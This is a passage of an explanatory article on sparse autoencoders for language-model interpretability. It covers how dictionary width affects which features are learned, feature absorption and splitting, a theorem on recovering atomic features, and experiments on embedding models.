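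That would take much more compute. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and the compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times the compute, even if no latents died. Gao and colleagues estimated that the number of tokens needed grew more slowly, as $n^{0.65}$. But they measured when the reconstruction error stopped improving, which depends mostly on common features, so their estimate may be too low for learning rare ones.

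The test probably misses some latents, because it checks only five per concept and relies on Sonnet's explanations. The word counts are also rough, since "lead", for example, is both an element and a common verb. And a missing latent doesn't show that the reconstruction lacks information about the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. If Sonnet represents some London boroughs in a similar way, they may have no separate directions for a wider dictionary to learn.

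### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

A latent for a specific concept could also be a combination of more general ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for both missing and combined concepts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). They argue that sparse autoencoders don't find such a set at any width.

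They tested whether dictionaries were complete by "stitching" them together. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, then added latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. If adding a latent lowers the squared error, it carries information the narrower dictionary missed, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already covered that information and the new latent duplicates it. Such a latent can instead replace its counterparts in the narrower dictionary.

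Cosine similarity predicts fairly well whether a latent from the wider dictionary will lower the error. On GPT-2, a latent usually did so if its decoder column had a similarity below 0.7 with every column of the narrower dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, where Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was about 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel by this rule. Adding them to the dictionary with 768 latents lowered its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on text containing this phrase than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider one.

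As with Claude 3 Sonnet, extra width adds information that was missing. It is harder to know what to conclude from the latents that are not novel.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some of the overlapping latents each resemble several latents in the narrower dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. Training with a sparsity penalty favours such combinations because they need fewer active latents, as with "the" in physics text.

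To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 columns in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It split the column for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the column for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

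The parts are fairly informative. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resemble the latents of a narrow dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with those latents' columns and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

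GPT-2 may still have a feature for Einstein. The parts explain 55% of the variance in the columns, far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random column in 768 dimensions. But 45% remains unexplained, and that remainder of the Einstein column could be a direction for Einstein himself. The latent might have picked up "scientist" and "German" because they tend to occur with him, much as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". The column would then be a mixture that includes a specific feature the narrow dictionary had missed.

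Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no correct width and that researchers should try several for each task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no dictionary as wide as Anthropic's. They also kept the sparsity penalty the same at every width. L0, the average number of latents active at once, stayed between 42 and 44 as the width grew from 6,144 latents to 98,304, so their wide dictionaries contained many more latents but could activate hardly any more at once.

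### A theory that starts from true features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assumed that a language model does have a fixed list of atomic features, or atoms, and worked out what autoencoders of different widths should then find.

Their postulate is that every activation $x$ is exactly

$$x = A s$$

The columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atoms, each of length 1. The vector $s$ holds their strengths, which are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any one text. The directions must also satisfy

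$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is a stronger form of Hillar and Sommer's condition that no activation has two different descriptions.

An earlier paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), separated the claim that a model stores features as directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. The postulate includes the first claim but needs only a weaker form of the second, that some function, linear or not, can recover the features' strengths.

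From this, Peng and colleagues proved that the list of atoms is unique in a fairly strong sense. Hillar and Sommer had compared only dictionaries with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The new theorem also covers dictionaries that are smaller or sparser. Suppose that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, and that another dictionary of the same well-behaved kind, with $n$ latents and at most $k$ active, rebuilds every activation exactly. It must then be the true dictionary, apart from the order of its columns, if any one of these holds:

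- $n = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $n < M$ and $k < 2K$

The last two cases can't happen, since the true dictionary has $M$ latents and needs $K$ of them. No exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ active latents, and one with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$.

The theorem doesn't apply to the example of the coloured shapes, where nine latents rebuild everything with one active latent instead of two. In that example, no shape is both red and blue, and colour and shape always have the same relative strength, so the theorem's conditions aren't met. If "blue" could be strong while "square" was weak, a single "blue square" latent couldn't rebuild the result, because its column mixes the two in a fixed proportion. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely the strengths of real features vary. Real text doesn't contain every combination of features, so the theorem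 can't apply to it exactly.

### The recovery principle

A real autoencoder has too few latents for all the atoms and doesn't reconstruct exactly. Peng and colleagues' main theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. The tail mass

$$T(n) = \sum_{j=n+1}^{M} p_j$$

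is the total frequency of all the atoms that wouldn't fit if the $n$ latents went to the $n$ most common ones. The autoencoder recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(n)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $M$. Here recovery means that one latent's column points close to the atom's direction and that the same latent fires on nearly the same texts.

The theorem assumes that $k$ equals $K$, that the autoencoder's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that for any two atoms, each often appears without the other. The strengths of the active atoms must also vary over the whole range from 0 to 1.

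The proof first bounds the autoencoder's error. Keeping the $n$ most common atoms and dropping the others gives an average squared error of at most $K\,T(n)$, so a well-trained autoencoder can't do much worse. If atom $i$ is common compared with this error, the autoencoder must reconstruct most combinations that include it accurately. The activations from one combination fill a $K$-dimensional space, and the main step shows that some set of $K$ latents must span nearly the same space.

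Combinations of two features illustrate the rest. Citations combined with Korean fill one plane, and citations combined with HTTP requests fill another. The two planes meet only along the citation direction. If one pair of latents spans the first plane and another pair spans the second, the pairs must share exactly one latent, and that latent's column must point along the citation direction.

The guarantee is weak in numerical terms. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $n^{1-\alpha}$. The condition then holds for about the first

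$$n^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

atoms, leaving out constants. For $\alpha = 2$ and 10,000 latents, the tail mass is about $1/10{,}000$ of the most common atom's frequency. The 100th atom has a relative frequency of $1/100^2$, which is the same, so the guarantee covers on the order of 100 atoms. With $C = 100$, it would cover only about 10. For $\alpha = 1.2$, it covers about five even without the constant. Under Zipf's law, where $\alpha = 1$, it covers essentially nothing.

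Autoencoders seem to do much better than this. The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet implies that the number of concepts found grows roughly in proportion to the number of live latents. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial sums of eight atoms out of 4,096 and recovered a far larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. They don't think their bound is the best possible, since it applies to any dictionary with a low enough error and doesn't take into account how training chooses among them.

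They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and verified their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### Parents, children and variable strengths

The recovery principle doesn't cover hierarchies, because a child such as "short" never appears without its parent, "starts with S". Peng and colleagues therefore proved another version for families of one parent and two children, in which a wide enough autoencoder has one latent that fires whenever the parent is present and another for each child.

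The new theorem doesn't guarantee the directions, for a reason that also explains when absorption can occur. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and child, with strengths $s_p$ and $s_c$. For any number $\lambda$,

$$s_p\,p + s_c\,c = (s_p + \lambda s_c)\,p + s_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

So one can add some of the parent to the child's column or subtract some from it, and adjust the parent latent to compensate. Absorption is the case $\lambda = -1$. If both strengths are 1, the parent latent then becomes 0 and the child's column becomes $p + c$, as happened with "short".

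Now suppose the child can be stronger than the parent, for example with a strength of 0.8 when the parent's is 0.5. With $\lambda = -1$, the parent latent would need a value of $-0.3$, which isn't possible because latents can't be negative. The theorem assumes that strengths like these occur, which rules out absorption in an exact reconstruction. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial examples, the child was never stronger than its parent, so the two results don't conflict. It is an open question which assumption is closer to real language models.

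### Latents that persist as width grows

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary will reappear in every wider one, that dictionaries trained on different text will share latents, and that a wide enough dictionary will recover both parents and children.

Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector that is useful for searching and comparing documents. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces vectors with 3,072 entries, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces vectors with 4,096. For each model, they embedded about 90 million questions, answers and other passages and trained nine TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. They increased $k$ with width, using 32 for autoencoders with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for larger ones with up to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest.

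A latent counts as persistent here if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider dictionary. The table also gives the share of Gemini latents that had a match in a dictionary of the same width trained from another seed.

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
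| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The number of persistent Gemini latents rises from 303 to 2,974 and then to 15,881, although the percentage that persist falls at the last step. This fits the idea that wider dictionaries contain a growing set of stable features.

The comparison with seeds shows that latents are lost for different reasons at different widths. At 512 latents, nearly all return with a new seed, but about four in ten disappear in at least one wider dictionary. Many of these must be mixtures that a narrow dictionary reliably learns and a wider one replaces, so a latent can be repeatable without being an atom. At 32,768 latents, the share that persists in wider dictionaries is only slightly below the share that returns with a new seed, so extra width may remove few latents beyond those that a change of seed would remove.

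The persistent latents also tend to be common, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time.

### Different text, different models

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. They made one pair of collections by separating data sets built from Wikipedia from the rest, and another pair by splitting the data sets at random. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. At most 15% of principal components, the directions that capture the most variation, had a match, and the figure was usually about 1%.

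Random directions would almost never match this closely, but principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they must be perpendicular to one another and a small change in the data can rotate several at once. Clustering would have been a stricter baseline. Both halves of the data surely contain many texts about food or music, and any method that groups similar texts might find the same groups in both.

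Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models with each other. The two models' directions are in different spaces, so the comparison uses correlations between latents' activations on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7, including latents for mechanical bearings, comments in source code and trade tariffs. Although only a small share matched, these matches are hard to explain as an accident of one model's training.

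### The letter "a" disappears and comes back

The hierarchy tests used word prefixes, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species from kingdom to genus. For every category, the researchers chose the best single latent on half the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. Average scores at every level of all three hierarchies were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

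Single letters are an example of an intermediate case. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words with that prefix on which the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" fires.

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have absorbed much of the "a" feature. In the widest dictionary, the general latent again covers all four groups, alongside narrower latents for each.

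Peng and colleagues describe the intermediate latents as molecules, meaning learned directions that combine several atoms. In their example, a model represents "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet is either a cat or a dog. A dictionary with one latent has to mix all three concepts. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no single latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately.

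If "pet" and "cat" always have the same strength, two latents already reconstruct everything exactly, with only one active at a time. But if "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" 0.5, the combined latent gives each of them 0.75, for a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents give no error. So variable strengths again make the atoms worth learning, but the autoencoder must also be able to activate two latents at once instead of one.

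When Peng and colleagues used $k = 128$ at the smaller widths too, the "a" feature no longer disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mostly result from too few active latents. The widest dictionaries recovered the general latent after $k$ had risen from 32 to 128, so its return isn't evidence that width alone repairs absorption.

Templeton and colleagues found that the columns closest to their Golden Gate Bridge latent belong to nearby places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Peng and colleagues suspect that these columns share a San Francisco component because the L1 penalty was too strong. In their own dictionaries, the median similarity between columns for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, though $k$ also doubled. One could test their explanation on "Einstein" by raising L0 in a wide GPT-2 dictionary. If Peng and colleagues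 are right, a meta-SAE should then explain much less of the dictionary's columns.

### Unfolding the "transform" latent

Polysemantic latents should also separate as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues' main example comes from the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary. The latent fires on mathematical transforms, but also on electrical transformers and on "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", a question about the Transformers toys and films.

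To break it into parts, they rebuilt its column from the columns of the widest dictionary, adding one at a time. At each step they chose the column that best matched the remaining error, then readjusted all the weights. They stopped when the squared error fell to 0.05, which took 17 columns. The five with the largest positive weights were for transforming in general (0.68), the Transformers franchise (0.20), change (0.17), electrical transformers (0.16) and sequences of geometric transformations (0.06).

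They then ran the wide dictionary on texts that activate the original latent:

| Text | Transform | Change | Franchise | Electrical | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a list of transforms in mathematics." | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| "are autobots stronger than decepticons?" | 0 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.032 | 0 |
| "why crgo core is used?" | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |
| Instructions for reflecting and moving a figure | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 |

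CRGO is a kind of steel used in the cores of electrical transformers. The question about Autobots shows the separation most clearly, because the franchise latent activates and the general "transform" latent doesn't. Neither that question nor the one about CRGO contains the word "transform", so the original latent wasn't just detecting a string of letters. Still, the word connects most of the latent's meanings, which makes it a milder case of mixing than the neuron for citations, HTTP requests and Korean.

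The weights show what the original latent's column contains, not when the latent fires. The wide dictionary's "change" latent fires on questions such as "how do i change my azure subscription?", but the original latent doesn't fire on many of the texts that activate the "change" latent. The researchers also picked the examples by hand, so the examples show that a mixed latent can separate but not how often this happens.

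### How far the tests reach

Embedding models are convenient for finding stable features, but they may not be typical. An embedding model's single vector summarises a whole text, while a text generator's residual stream also has to carry information about position and the next word. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as an obvious next test. Even in embeddings, the features one can find depend on how the input is worded. Peng and colleagues could not reliably detect a city's continent from its name with any dictionary until they put the name into the question "what continent is [city] in".

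The rising $k$ makes the effect of width hard to isolate. Peng and colleagues retrained the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents at $k = 128$ and compared them with the same wider dictionaries as before. At 4,096 latents, the persistent share fell from 73 to 59% for Gemini and from 69 to 64% for Nemotron. So persistence doesn't require the rising $k$, although most of the results were better with it.

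A possible reason is that a wide dictionary has too few frequently active latents for its common features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it fires about as often as that feature occurs. At a fixed $k$, the average latent fires less often as the dictionary grows.

Latents can also persist in wider dictionaries for reasons other than being atoms. Peng and colleagues found twelve latents related to months and showed that their activations alone reproduce the curved arrangement of dates in the embeddings. They take this as a sign that atoms can account for curved features. But we would also expect twelve latents that each cover part of the year if the model stored the date as a circle and the autoencoder tiled it, as in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. Such latents could persist in wider dictionaries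 for as long as they were useful.

The analysis of molecules has a more basic limitation, because it uses the widest dictionary's columns in place of the true features and counts each one as a single atom, whatever it represents. Peng and colleagues didn't train a second dictionary of that width with another seed, and a comparison across seeds at 32,768 latents found matches for only 54% of them. Some of the columns also look as if they could be divided further. The widest dictionary's general "transform" latent, for example, responds to Fourier-style mathematics, to the transformation of healthy cells into cancerous ones and, more weakly, to the "transform" boundaries between tectonic plates.
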